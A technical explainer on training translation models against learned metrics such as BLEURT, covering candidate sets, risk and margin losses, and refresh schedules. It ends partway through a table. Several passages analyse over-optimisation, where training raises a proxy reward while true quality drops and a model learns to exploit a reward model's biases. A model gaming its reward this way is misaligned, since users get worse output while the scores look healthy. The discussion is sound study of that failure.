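# Training against a learned reward model over a fixed candidate set: unstable ranking losses and over-optimisation

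## Training a text generator against a learned score

Reward optimisation is a stage of training that adjusts a text generator so that its outputs score higher with an automatic judge. In machine translation it usually follows ordinary training on hundreds of thousands or millions of source sentences, each paired with a human translation called the reference. Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but it never scores a whole translation that the model itself produced. In reward optimisation, the model generates several translations of a sentence, the judge scores them, and an update shifts the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

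The score can come from a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, such as BLEURT, a metric from Google Research. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation models to score higher on BLEURT. This kind of training can fail to raise the score, or it can raise the score while the translations get worse. The two problems have different remedies.

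### How a model scores and picks a sentence

A neural translation model writes from left to right. Given the source sentence X and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation Y is the product of its token probabilities. Such products get tiny, so in practice one adds logarithms instead. But a sum of logarithms favours short sentences, since every further token adds another negative number, and the usual cure is to divide by the length:

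model score of Y = (1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X), summed over t = 1 … T

Here T is the number of tokens in Y. The model score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A score of −0.48 means that the model gave the tokens of that sentence a geometric mean probability of about 62 per cent, and −1.00 corresponds to about 37 per cent.

Nobody can compute this for every possible sentence, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows about a billion two-token openings. The standard shortcut is beam search. With a beam of four, the program starts with the four best partial translations, extends each by every possible next token, keeps the four highest-scoring extensions, and repeats until the sentences end. The user sees the finished translation with the highest model score. The search can miss the best sentence, because a good translation with an unlikely first word may be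 discarded early.

The N outputs that the model generates for one input form the candidate set. All but the highest-scoring output are normally discarded, but training can use them too. Training compares outputs only within this set.

### From BLEU to BLEURT

BLEU, which dates from 2002, computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from one to four) that also occur in the reference, and averages the shares over the values of n. A brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, because they could otherwise score well by leaving out every doubtful word.

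Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the budget on Friday". The output "the committee rejected the budget on Friday" matches six of seven words and four of six word pairs. "On Friday the panel passed the budget" matches five words and two pairs. BLEU therefore gives a higher score to the sentence that reverses the meaning. Shu and colleagues point out that BLEU does not distinguish a harmless synonym from a critical mistake, and that shuffling the n-grams of a translation can leave its score nearly unchanged. They also cite earlier work on the 2019 contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Among the top few systems there, almost every automatic metric lost its correlation with human judgement, and BLEU did worst of several. Two candidates that differ only in words absent from the reference also tend to get the same BLEU score, so the score cannot be used to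 rank them in training.

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) replaces the counting with a prediction of the human rating. It starts from BERT, a language network already trained to fill in blanked-out words. The network reads the reference and the candidate together and produces a list of vectors. A linear layer turns the first vector, which represents the pair as a whole, into a single number, the predicted rating. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

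Human ratings are scarce, though. For the 2017 WMT data there were 5,360 training records. So Sellam and colleagues put a synthetic stage in between. They took 1.8 million sentences from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions by three methods: blanking out words and letting BERT refill them, translating into another language and back, and dropping words at random. No human rated these pairs. The network learned instead to predict nine signals that a computer can produce cheaply:

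- BLEU, ROUGE (another overlap count) and BERTscore (a similarity between word vectors);
- four estimates of how likely one sentence is as a back-translation of the other, through French and through German, in both directions;
- whether one sentence entails or contradicts the other;
- whether the altered version came from back-translation or from refilled blanks.

Only then did the network see human ratings.

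BLEURT agreed with human judgments much better than BLEU did. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). On the 2017 data, BLEURT averaged 0.625 and sentence-level BLEU 0.324. On the noisier 2019 data, they averaged 0.338 and 0.227.

In one stress test, Sellam and colleagues trained on low-rated translations and tested on high-rated ones, to imitate a metric judging better systems than those it learned from. Every metric agreed less with humans as the test translations improved, probably because good translations are harder to tell from each other than from bad ones. Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT dropped below BLEU once the training data was skewed far enough towards poor translations, but adding that stage let it hold up in all but the most extreme setting. Training a generator against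 BLEURT is meant to move its output towards higher quality, the range where BLEURT discriminates worst.

BLEURT is no longer the obvious choice. The best-known learned metric, a neural network trained on human ratings to score outputs, is COMET. It reads both the source sentence and the reference, while its variant COMETKiwi does without the reference. The baselines announced for the WMT26 (2026) evaluation contest include COMET-22 but not BLEURT. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's MetricX-25, which fits the same kind of predictor to the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3. The strongest judges in 2026, however, are general-purpose language models prompted for a grade. In the WMT26 results reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash reaches an average agreement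 with humans of 0.830 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.828, against 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.746 for chrF, which counts matching character sequences. A year earlier, such judges led only at ranking whole systems. On single segments, which a training signal has to score, Lavie and colleagues found GPT-4.1 at 0.489 and chrF at 0.554. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) reports that even open models under 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics at the system level. A prompted language model can fill the same role in training as a learned metric, though it isn't strictly one because it need not be trained on translation ratings.

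### A problem with two levels

Given a metric R, the aim is to train the model to produce translations that score well. Shu and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem nested inside another.

Upper level: choose the parameters θ that maximise R(Ŷ).

Lower level: Ŷ is the candidate in S(X, θ, N) with the highest log p(Y | X; θ).

S(X, θ, N) is the candidate set, the N translations of X that a model with parameters θ can reach by, for example, beam search. The formula uses the plain log probability, but Shu and colleagues use the length-normalised version when they measure model scores, as does the example below. The metric appears only in the upper level and isn't used to choose the translation. BLEURT couldn't be used for that anyway, because it needs a reference and a user's sentence arrives without one. The model picks the translation by its own score, so training has to change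 the parameters so that this translation also scores well on the metric.

Ŷ is the model's top candidate. Shu and colleagues call its reward, R(Ŷ), the best-response reward, because Ŷ is the lower level's best response to a given θ. The top-reward candidate is the one with the highest R in the set. When the two coincide, reordering the set brings no further gain, but they often differ. Shu and colleagues took the four best beam-search candidates for sentences from German–English and Japanese–English data, averaged τ over 10,000 samples, and found that the model score had an extremely low correlation with both BLEU and BLEURT. This leaves a lot of room to raise either metric by reordering the candidates, if the metric is worth raising.

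Gradient methods cannot maximise R(Ŷ) directly, because a slight change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged. For a given set of candidates, the same sentence stays on top and earns the same reward until another overtakes it, and then the reward changes abruptly. R may also have no usable gradient of its own, as with BLEU. Exact ties for first place would be a further complication, but Shu and colleagues assume there are none. Training therefore minimises a substitute loss, computed from the candidates' rewards and model scores, in the hope that this will raise R(Ŷ).

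R is also a substitute. People want a translation system to have high true quality, meaning quality as measured by human judges or, in simulations, by a stronger "gold" reward model in their place. Training raises R, the proxy reward, which can come from a learned metric or any other reward model.

True quality is hard to measure. Annotators at WMT26 see three translations at a time, mark the errors in each, and give each a score from 0 to 100. When the Tencent Hunyuan Team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations on such a scale, the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points. A claim about true quality therefore needs many ratings, because a single one is weak evidence.

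Still, some gaps between a learned metric's scores and true translation quality are too wide for annotator noise to explain. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET-22 empty strings in place of English–German translations. The empty strings scored 0.335 on average, where a real system scored 0.837 and the rating guidelines call for zero. Ukrainian text submitted for a Russian task scored 0.797, against 0.853 for actual Russian. They attribute the empty-string result to COMET's training data, which likely contained no empty translations that humans had rated zero. A metric is trained on translations that people have rated, and its scores are unreliable for text outside that range.

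### Five candidates and two failures

The following numbers are invented. They describe one source sentence for which the model has generated five candidates.

| Candidate | Model score | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| B | −0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C | −0.62 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| D | −0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| E | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The values in the proxy column are plausible BLEURT scores. BLEURT has no fixed range, but Shu and colleagues found that their baseline models' outputs had a mean score of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so A and D are both roughly one standard deviation above that mean. True quality is on the same scale to make the columns easy to compare.

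The model outputs A because A has the highest model score, −0.48, so the best-response reward is 0.60. D has the highest reward, 0.65, so a training method that works as intended will push D toward the top of the model's ranking. But by true quality, A is the best of the five candidates and D is only third.

Training can lower the reward it is meant to raise. Suppose an update lowers A to −0.58 and lifts D only to −0.80. A and D have moved closer together, as intended, but B, unchanged at −0.55, now ranks highest. The model therefore outputs B, and the best-response reward falls from 0.60 to 0.10, while true quality falls from 0.62 to 0.15. Whether this happens depends on the loss and on which candidates it pushes up and down; a better metric would not have prevented it. The failure is easy to detect by tracking the best-response reward on held-out sentences.

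Suppose training works and D ends up on top. The best-response reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and every chart of the training run looks healthy, but true quality has fallen by about half, from 0.62 to 0.30. This is over-optimisation on a single sentence. A more stable loss would only make it happen more reliably. Detecting it requires measuring true quality, or at least using a different judge, because nothing computed from the proxy will reveal it.

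The proxy in the table is reasonably good. It orders eight of the ten pairs of candidates the same way true quality does, which gives a τ of 0.6. BLEURT achieved about the same τ on the 2017 data, although that figure compares translations of different sentences and so is only loosely comparable. Both of the proxy's mistakes involve D, the candidate that training selects. Average agreement is a poor guide here because optimisation favours the candidate with the highest score, and an overrated candidate is more likely than others to have it.

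Over-optimisation becomes more likely the further training moves a model from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each output drawn from the trained model, we divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the original and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these values. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that were unlikely under the original.

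Suppose a toy model has only two possible outputs, and produces A 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. If training moves it to an even split, its KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). If training swaps the two proportions, the divergence is 1.76. These values depend only on the probabilities, so they would be the same if D were the better translation.

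## Generating the candidates and deciding how long to keep them

The table of candidates A to E doesn't show where they came from. Whoever sets up the training has to decide how the model generates candidates, how many to generate, whether to add translations from elsewhere, and how many updates to make before generating new candidates.

### Beam search or sampling

Beam search returns the most probable translations it can find, and these are often near-copies of each other. Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the candidates vary more and some are poor. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, using IWSLT'14 German–English, a benchmark with 160,000 training pairs. Beam search gave a higher validation BLEU at every set size they tried. A likely reason is that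 the translation shown to the user is also the top result of a beam search, and the sentences that could replace it after a small update are mostly the others in the beam.

Shu and colleagues found, however, that beam candidates vary so little that they often differ only in words absent from the reference. BLEU then gives them the same score, and the sentence adds nothing to the update. Training was steadier with BLEURT.

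### How many candidates

A ranking loss needs at least two candidates to compare. Edunov and colleagues usually generated 16 per sentence as a compromise between accuracy and speed, and used 5 in some side experiments. Shu and colleagues generated 10, although their models translate with a beam of only 4. Their loss compares the candidates with the highest and lowest rewards, and they expected these two to change less often in a larger set, which would make training more stable.

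Every extra candidate takes time, because the model has to write it token by token and the metric has to score it. With 10 candidates, 1,000 iterations took Shu and colleagues about 80 minutes on 16 GPUs. Extra candidates also stop helping at some point. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on maths problems and gained nothing from using more than 8 answers per problem with one of its methods. A larger set is also more likely to contain a candidate that the metric overrates, like D.

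### Adding the human reference

The training data already includes a good human translation of every sentence, and this reference can be added to the candidate set. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) starts each set with the reference and then adds sampled translations. Edunov and colleagues found that including the reference can destabilise training. Their model kept the reference's score slightly above the rest but learned to give low probability to nearly everything, which ruined the candidates it generated.

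In the example, suppose the human reference, R, has a model score of −2.00, well below the scores of A to E. Converting each score back into an average token probability and dividing by the total for all six sentences gives R a share of about 5 per cent. Now suppose training lowers R to −2.50 and the other five to −4.00. R's share rises to 47 per cent. A loss that depends only on these shares improves a great deal, although all six sentences have become less probable. The lost probability has gone to sentences outside the set, which the loss does not cover, and the next beam search will find some of them. Without R, the loss puts less pressure on the model to lower all the probabilities, because the candidate with the highest reward is already about as probable as the others and a modest reordering is enough.

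Edunov and colleagues therefore left the reference out and used the candidate with the highest BLEU as a "pseudo-reference". They still needed the human reference to compute BLEU.

### Whose outputs to use

The set can also include another system's translations. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, tested this on ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. In the first setting, each source sentence had three candidates: the model's own translation, GPT-4's and the human reference. The learned metric xCOMET-QE, which needs no reference, scored all three. The highest scorer became the "chosen" translation and the lowest the "rejected" one. In the second setting, the model itself produced all the candidates, with 50 samples per sentence.

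They trained with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a loss that raises the probability of the chosen translation both directly and relative to the rejected one. All of these sets were offline. The table gives results on the WMT22 test data, where chrF is the character-matching score mentioned earlier.

| Candidates used in training | xCOMET-QE, into English | xCOMET-QE, out of English | chrF, out of English |
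|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 87.80 | 91.91 | 49.49 |
| Own, GPT-4 and reference | 89.95 | 92.75 | 47.69 |
| Own and reference | 88.81 | 92.22 | 46.82 |
| Own and GPT-4 | 89.91 | 92.44 | 50.67 |
| 50 of its own samples | 89.35 | 92.69 | 49.02 |
| Reference always chosen | 81.95 | 86.97 | 39.81 |

Using only the model's own samples as candidates achieved 72 per cent of the gain from using three sources when translating into English and 93 per cent when translating out of English, and it lowered chrF much less. After tuning the quality of the chosen and rejected samples, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues slightly exceeded the three-source gain out of English. A team without access to a stronger system therefore loses little by using its own model's samples.

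In the last row, where the reference was always the chosen translation, the model ended up worse than before training on all three scores, including the metric used to pick the pairs. Ordinary training on the same references improved xCOMET-QE in both directions (to 88.04 and 92.35), so the references were usable, and the harm came from contrasting them with the model's own kind of output. This resembles what Edunov and colleagues saw, but the cause may be different, since CPO has a term that pushes up the probability of the chosen translation. All three scores are automatic and nobody rated the translations by hand, so the comparison shows only how well each set raised the proxy reward.

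### When to refresh the set

"Fixed candidate set" can describe two different procedures. Shu and colleagues run a new beam search in every training iteration and hold its 10 candidates constant only while they compute one update. They assume that a small change to the parameters does not change which sentences are in the set. Under that assumption, the update can raise the best-response reward only by reordering the candidates, so they treat the task as a ranking problem. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the tenth and eleventh candidates are nearly tied, but the next beam search corrects the error.

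The other procedure is to generate the candidates once, before training. But the assumption won't hold for the whole run, as this requires.

Edunov and colleagues compared online and offline candidates on IWSLT'14, using five beam-search candidates per sentence and a combination of risk loss and ordinary token-level training. Their starting model scored 32.21 BLEU. Online candidates raised this to 32.85 and offline ones to 32.44, so offline training achieved only about a third of the gain. The 0.41 gap is small but larger than the variation between repeated runs of their models, which was typically about 0.1. However, offline training processed data 26 times as fast, because generating candidates one token at a time is slow.

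The weakness of offline candidates is that they go stale as the model changes. Suppose training on the stored set A to E has put D first by a comfortable margin, with the rest in the right order. A margin loss on that set is now zero, and training on this sentence stops. But the changed model may now favour a new sentence F, which has a proxy reward of 0.05 and was too improbable to appear in the original beam. The user then gets F, while the best-response reward on the stored set still appears to be 0.65. Tracking that reward therefore requires freshly generated candidates. Edunov and colleagues warn that a model may separate its stored candidates perfectly after a single update, and the loss can then no longer correct mistakes that the search makes later.

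### Evidence from language models

Their experiment is old and used a small translation model, but the same question has come up again in preference training of large language models. The usual loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the gap between the log probabilities of a chosen and a rejected answer, measured relative to a reference copy of the model. DPO works with answers from any source, so one can vary the refresh interval without changing the loss.

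Lanchantin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, a learned reward model scored the answers, and GPT-4o then judged the trained model on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark, with a correction for answer length.

| New candidates | Maths accuracy (Math500, %) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.4 | 32.0 |
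| Never | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | too unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 62.8 |

Offline training achieved a little over half as much gain in maths as refreshing at every update, and about a quarter as much in instruction following. Refreshing every 10 updates did almost as well as refreshing every time. Edunov and colleagues had proposed infrequent regeneration as future work, and these results suggest it would have recovered most of what they lost.

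Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a closer match to the never-refreshed set in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts. One version generated new pairs of summaries in each of five rounds, while the other made five passes over the pairs from the first round. The second version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. This matters for the 26-fold speed advantage, because extra passes over stale candidates may not improve the model. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 32.0 to 41.3 per cent after three passes over the original pairs, and to 45.4 per cent after three rounds with new ones.

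How often the candidates need refreshing seems to depend on how fast the model changes. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one copy of the model writes answers while another trains, so the answers always lag a little. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. When they doubled the interval between refreshes from 8 updates to 16, the highest learning rate that stayed stable in their tests halved, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷. Above the limit, reward often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. So staleness depends more on how far the model moves between refreshes than on the number of updates alone. The assumption of Shu and colleagues also depends on this distance.

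*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that lag can build up both while an answer is being written and while it waits for the trainer, and finds that limiting the lag can speed up improvement. A short lag may be harmless, however. In *DORA* (2026), answers that were one model version old passed checks less often than current ones, 55.6 against 58.9 per cent, but the gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to still be in progress when the model is updated. The comparison shows that the older answers were no worse as answers, but not that they train the model equally well.

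Fresh candidates are not always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own new answers with training on a static collection. One round on its own answers raised Llama-3's win rate by 9.5 points, against 3.1 for the static collection. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the static collection. Phi-2, weaker still, lost 1.6 points by training on its own answers. The static answers came from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, rather than from an earlier version of each model, so the experiment is better evidence about whose outputs to use than about staleness. After a round on the static collection, Zephyr gained more from its own answers (12.5 points, against 3.0 from the static collection), perhaps because it first had to learn to write answers worth comparing.

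*CroCo* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the rest. In its test, offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. According to the paper, online training keeps optimising against the reward model on new kinds of output and so learns to exploit its biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed batch. Similarly, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a weak labelling model that becomes less suited to the answers it has to judge as the trained model changes. Both accounts could plausibly apply to a metric like BLEURT, which is also unreliable outside the range of its training data.

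On balance, the newer evidence supports Edunov and colleagues' view that a model should not train indefinitely on one batch of its old outputs. It doesn't support regenerating at every update as a rule, and it gives a reason for caution when the judge is weak. A middle course that needs little extra computation, described in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), is to generate a batch from the current model each time training starts or resumes.

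### The coverage limit

Refreshing also matters because a candidate set limits what training can achieve. In the example, the highest proxy reward is 0.65, so reordering the five candidates cannot raise the best-response reward above that. A translation the model did not generate might score 0.90, but a loss computed on A to E has no term for it. An update might happen to make that translation more probable, since all sentences share the same parameters, but the loss would not measure the improvement.

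Drawing more candidates raises the quality of the best one available. The 50 samples that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues drew per sentence were varied enough to yield chosen translations with an average xCOMET-QE of 97.3, against 97.2 for the best of the model, GPT-4 and the reference. A stronger source of candidates can help too, and removing GPT-4 from the three-source set eliminated about half of the gain in translation into English. But if a model produces a certain good translation once in 10,000 samples, a set of 50 will contain it only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

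Refreshing the candidate set can raise the limit on quality step by step, because if one round makes good translations more common, the next round's set is likely to contain better ones. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified class of models. Let C measure how poorly the original model's samples cover the outputs of the ideal model. To reach an error of ε, a learner restricted to those original samples needs on the order of C/ε² of them in the worst case, while one that resamples after each round needs about C · ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 C against 4.6 C. The proof assumes that the preference labels follow the true reward, which is not guaranteed when they come from a learned metric. Resampling is also still limited by what the model is able to generate. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training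 mainly as reshaping what a model already produces.

The ceiling on true quality can be lower than the ceiling on reward. In the example, the model already outputs A, which has the highest true quality of the five candidates, so reordering the set cannot improve the translation the user receives.

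## Choosing a loss that turns rewards into updates

Once the candidates have scores, updating the parameters requires a direction to move them in. The best-response reward has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until another candidate ranks first. A neural metric such as BLEURT doesn't solve this. It is differentiable with respect to its input vectors, but no gradient passes through the choice of discrete tokens that make up a translation.

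The usual solution is to treat the rewards as fixed numbers and differentiate only the probabilities or scores that the model gives its outputs, which change smoothly with the model's parameters. One family of losses is designed to raise the average reward, and another to rank the candidates by reward.

### Raising the expected reward

The policy-gradient method replaces the reward of the model's top candidate with the average reward of an output drawn at random from the model:

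J(θ) = Σ p(Y | X) · R(Y), summed over every possible Y

Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J is also an average:

∇J = average of R(Y) · ∇log p(Y | X), over outputs Y drawn from the model

A few samples are enough to estimate the gradient of the expected reward, and training often uses only one. REINFORCE, the standard algorithm, draws an output and raises its log probability in proportion to its reward. It keeps one output in memory at a time and needs no candidate set.

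With a reward that is never negative, such as BLEU, this raises the probability of every sampled output. If the model happens to draw B, whose reward is 0.10, B becomes more likely. Over many samples, the better outputs gain probability faster and displace the rest, but a single update can easily favour a bad output. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the running average of past rewards. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one, but sampled outputs that score below the baseline become less likely. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) applies the same rule word by word, making a word more likely if the reward exceeds the baseline and less likely otherwise.

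The risk loss also uses an average, but only over the candidate set:

L = −Σ w(Y) · R(Y), summed over the set, where w(Y) = p(Y | X)^α / Σ p(Y′ | X)^α

The weights w are the model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one within the set. The exponent α controls how strongly they favour the likeliest candidates. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, give the gradient in a form that simplifies to

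∇L = −α Σ w(Y) · (R(Y) − R̄) · ∇log p(Y | X)

where R̄ is the weighted mean reward of the set. An update therefore raises candidates with above-average rewards and lowers the others, so the mean acts as a built-in baseline.

For the five candidates, we can use length-normalised probabilities, as Edunov and colleagues did. Each candidate's weight is then e raised to its model score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all five, and the factor α drops out.

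| Candidate | Weight | Reward | Reward minus mean | Push on the model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.27 | +0.066 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.23 | −0.054 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.40 | +0.07 | +0.014 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.65 | +0.32 | +0.051 |
| E | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.53 | −0.078 |

The mean reward is 0.33, so the update raises A, C and D and lowers B and E. The push on a candidate grows with its distance from the mean: C is close to average and hardly moves, while E gets the strongest push. If the five scores moved by exactly these amounts, the mean reward would rise to 0.35 and A would stay on top. (In a real network the candidates share parameters, so a push on one also moves the others.)

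A gets a stronger push than D because it has more weight, even though D has the higher reward. D therefore falls further behind at first. It starts to catch up only when the mean reward gets close to 0.60, where the push on A falls to zero. If A had twice D's weight by then, D would start to catch up at a mean of 0.55. The risk loss is therefore slow to promote an unlikely candidate with a slightly higher reward. That helps here because the metric scores D too highly.

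The weights depend heavily on length normalisation. If all five sentences had ten tokens and we used their raw probabilities, A would get 57 per cent of the weight and D less than 1 per cent. The push on D would shrink from 0.051 to 0.002, and C would go down instead of up because the mean would be 0.43. Setting α to 0.1 would restore the original weights in this case. An α very close to zero makes the weights almost equal but also makes the gradient vanish, so α needs tuning, as Choshen and colleagues note.

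The risk loss uses a lot of memory because the program has to keep the network's intermediate results for every candidate to compute a gradient, so memory use grows with N. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* used 100 samples per sentence. Computing the weights first and then processing the candidates one by one saves memory but takes longer.

### Whether the reward does any work

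Choshen and colleagues prove that the risk loss does not maximise the expected reward J, and that training can settle at parameters that are not even a local maximum of J. This happens because the loss rescales probabilities within the candidate set. A candidate's rescaled weight can rise only if the weights of other candidates fall, whereas its probability under the model can rise when the probability of any other sentence falls. Failing to maximise J matters less if the aim is to raise the best-response reward, since J is only a substitute for that.

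More seriously, they also suspected that policy-gradient training mostly made the model more confident in what it already favoured. In simulations of a single token choice, REINFORCE made the best token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In a real translation model, when the correct token was not ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Policy-gradient training raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, but a constant reward, which contains no information about quality, gave similar gains.

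In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the test in two settings. In one, the model had already trained on the same kind of text, and in the other it had to adapt to a new domain. The figures are BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| Further training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
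| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Risk loss, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The reward clearly matters in the new domain, because a constant reward achieves nothing there. The small differences in the first column may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little effect. Adding the baseline nearly doubles the policy-gradient gain in the new domain, which suggests that these methods work in large part by making bad outputs less likely. The risk loss does this too, but it uses five outputs per sentence instead of one, so its lead can't be attributed to the loss alone.

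### Ranking the best candidate first

Ranking losses aim directly at the order of the candidates. The simplest one raises the likelihood of the top-reward candidate, Y*:

L = −log p(Y* | X)

This loss pushes D up and needs only one candidate in memory. But Shu and colleagues point out that a model can reduce it by sharpening its probabilities without changing the order of the candidates. Edunov and colleagues used a version that divides p(Y*) by the total probability of the set. This pushes D up and every other candidate down in proportion to its probability. A, the second-best candidate, gets the strongest downward push because it is the most likely.

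Margin losses compare scores instead. The multi-margin loss requires Y* to beat each of the other candidates by a margin:

L = Σ max(0, m − s(Y*) + s(Y)), summed over all Y other than Y*, with m = c · (R(Y*) − R(Y))

Here s is a length-normalised score and c is a constant that scales the margins. Edunov et al. and Shu et al. take s from the network's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities. The example uses the model score instead, with c = 1. D's score then has to exceed A's by 0.05 and E's by 0.85. D misses the required margin in all four comparisons, so the loss pushes each of the other candidates down by one unit and D up by four. Memory must again hold all N candidates.

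The max-margin loss keeps only one of these comparisons, the one with the highest-scoring competitor Ŷ:

L = max(0, m − s(Y*) + s(Ŷ)), with m = c · (R(Y*) − R(Ŷ))

In the example the competitor is A. D trails it by 0.42 and should lead by 0.05, so the loss is 0.47. The update raises D and lowers A by one unit each, and has no term for B, C or E. Computing the gradient therefore requires only two candidates in memory, compared with ten or more for the risk loss. This was an advantage for Shu and colleagues, who had to fit both a translation model and BLEURT in memory. All the candidates still have to be generated and scored.

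The two teams define the competitor slightly differently. For Edunov and colleagues, Ŷ is the candidate with the highest model score. If D already ranks first, however narrowly, it is compared with itself and the loss is zero. Shu and colleagues exclude the top-reward candidate, so their loss stays above zero until D leads by the full margin.

Both margin losses use a hinge, max(0, …), which pushes with constant force until the margin is reached and then stops. The size of the reward gap affects only when it stops. A is almost as good as D by the metric, yet the max-margin loss pushes A down as hard as it would push a terrible translation in the same position. The risk loss would push A up. This difference explains the instability that Shu and colleagues later saw with max-margin training on BLEURT.

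The risk loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the model gives the best candidate more probability, even after the ranking is correct. In a toy example in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, two models rank three candidates in the same, correct order. The first gives the best candidate a probability of 0.5 and has a risk of −0.71, while the second gives it 0.7 and has a risk of −0.83.

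### An early comparison

Edunov and colleagues compared these losses on IWSLT'14 German–English, with BLEU as the reward. Each figure is the average BLEU score of five runs from different random starting points.

| Loss | BLEU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level baseline | 32.23 | 0.10 |
| Max-margin | 32.55 | 0.09 |
| Multi-margin | 32.59 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood of the top-reward candidate, within the set | 32.68 | 0.09 |
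| Softmax-margin | 32.71 | 0.07 |
| Risk | 32.84 | 0.08 |

Softmax-margin is a variant of the likelihood loss that penalises high-cost candidates more heavily. The risk loss did best, beating max-margin by 0.29, about three times the standard deviation of a single run. Max-margin and multi-margin scored almost the same, so comparing D with every other candidate gained almost nothing over comparing it with one.

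Edunov and colleagues did not report that max-margin training was unstable, but they mixed each sequence-level loss in the table with an ordinary token-level loss, which may have steadied it. The mixing also improved the results. In the five-candidate experiment described earlier, the combination reached 32.85, against 32.45 for the risk loss alone. The reward was also BLEU rather than a learned metric, so the comparison can't settle which loss is best for a learned metric. Later work such as *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) applied minimum risk training to learned metrics.

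### Ranking the whole list

All the ranking losses so far single out one winner. A model can bring its max-margin loss to zero while the order of the remaining candidates is completely wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, made this objection and trained summarisation models to rank the whole list. Their loss sorts the candidates from highest to lowest reward, Y₁ to Y_N, and compares every pair:

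L = Σ max(0, s(Yⱼ) − s(Yᵢ) + (j − i) · λ), summed over all pairs with i < j

The required margin grows with the number of places between the two candidates in the ranking, but not with the size of the reward gap. The score s is a candidate's log probability divided by a power of its length. Computing the loss requires holding all N candidates in memory.

The correct order by reward in the example is D, A, C, B, E. With λ = 0.01, four of the ten pairs violate their margins: D should be above A, C and B, and C should be above B. The table shows the resulting pushes alongside those of the earlier losses. Only the pattern within a column is meaningful, since the learning rate sets the overall scale.

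| Candidate | Reward | Risk | Likelihood within the set | Multi-margin | Max-margin | List ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.07 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.23 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
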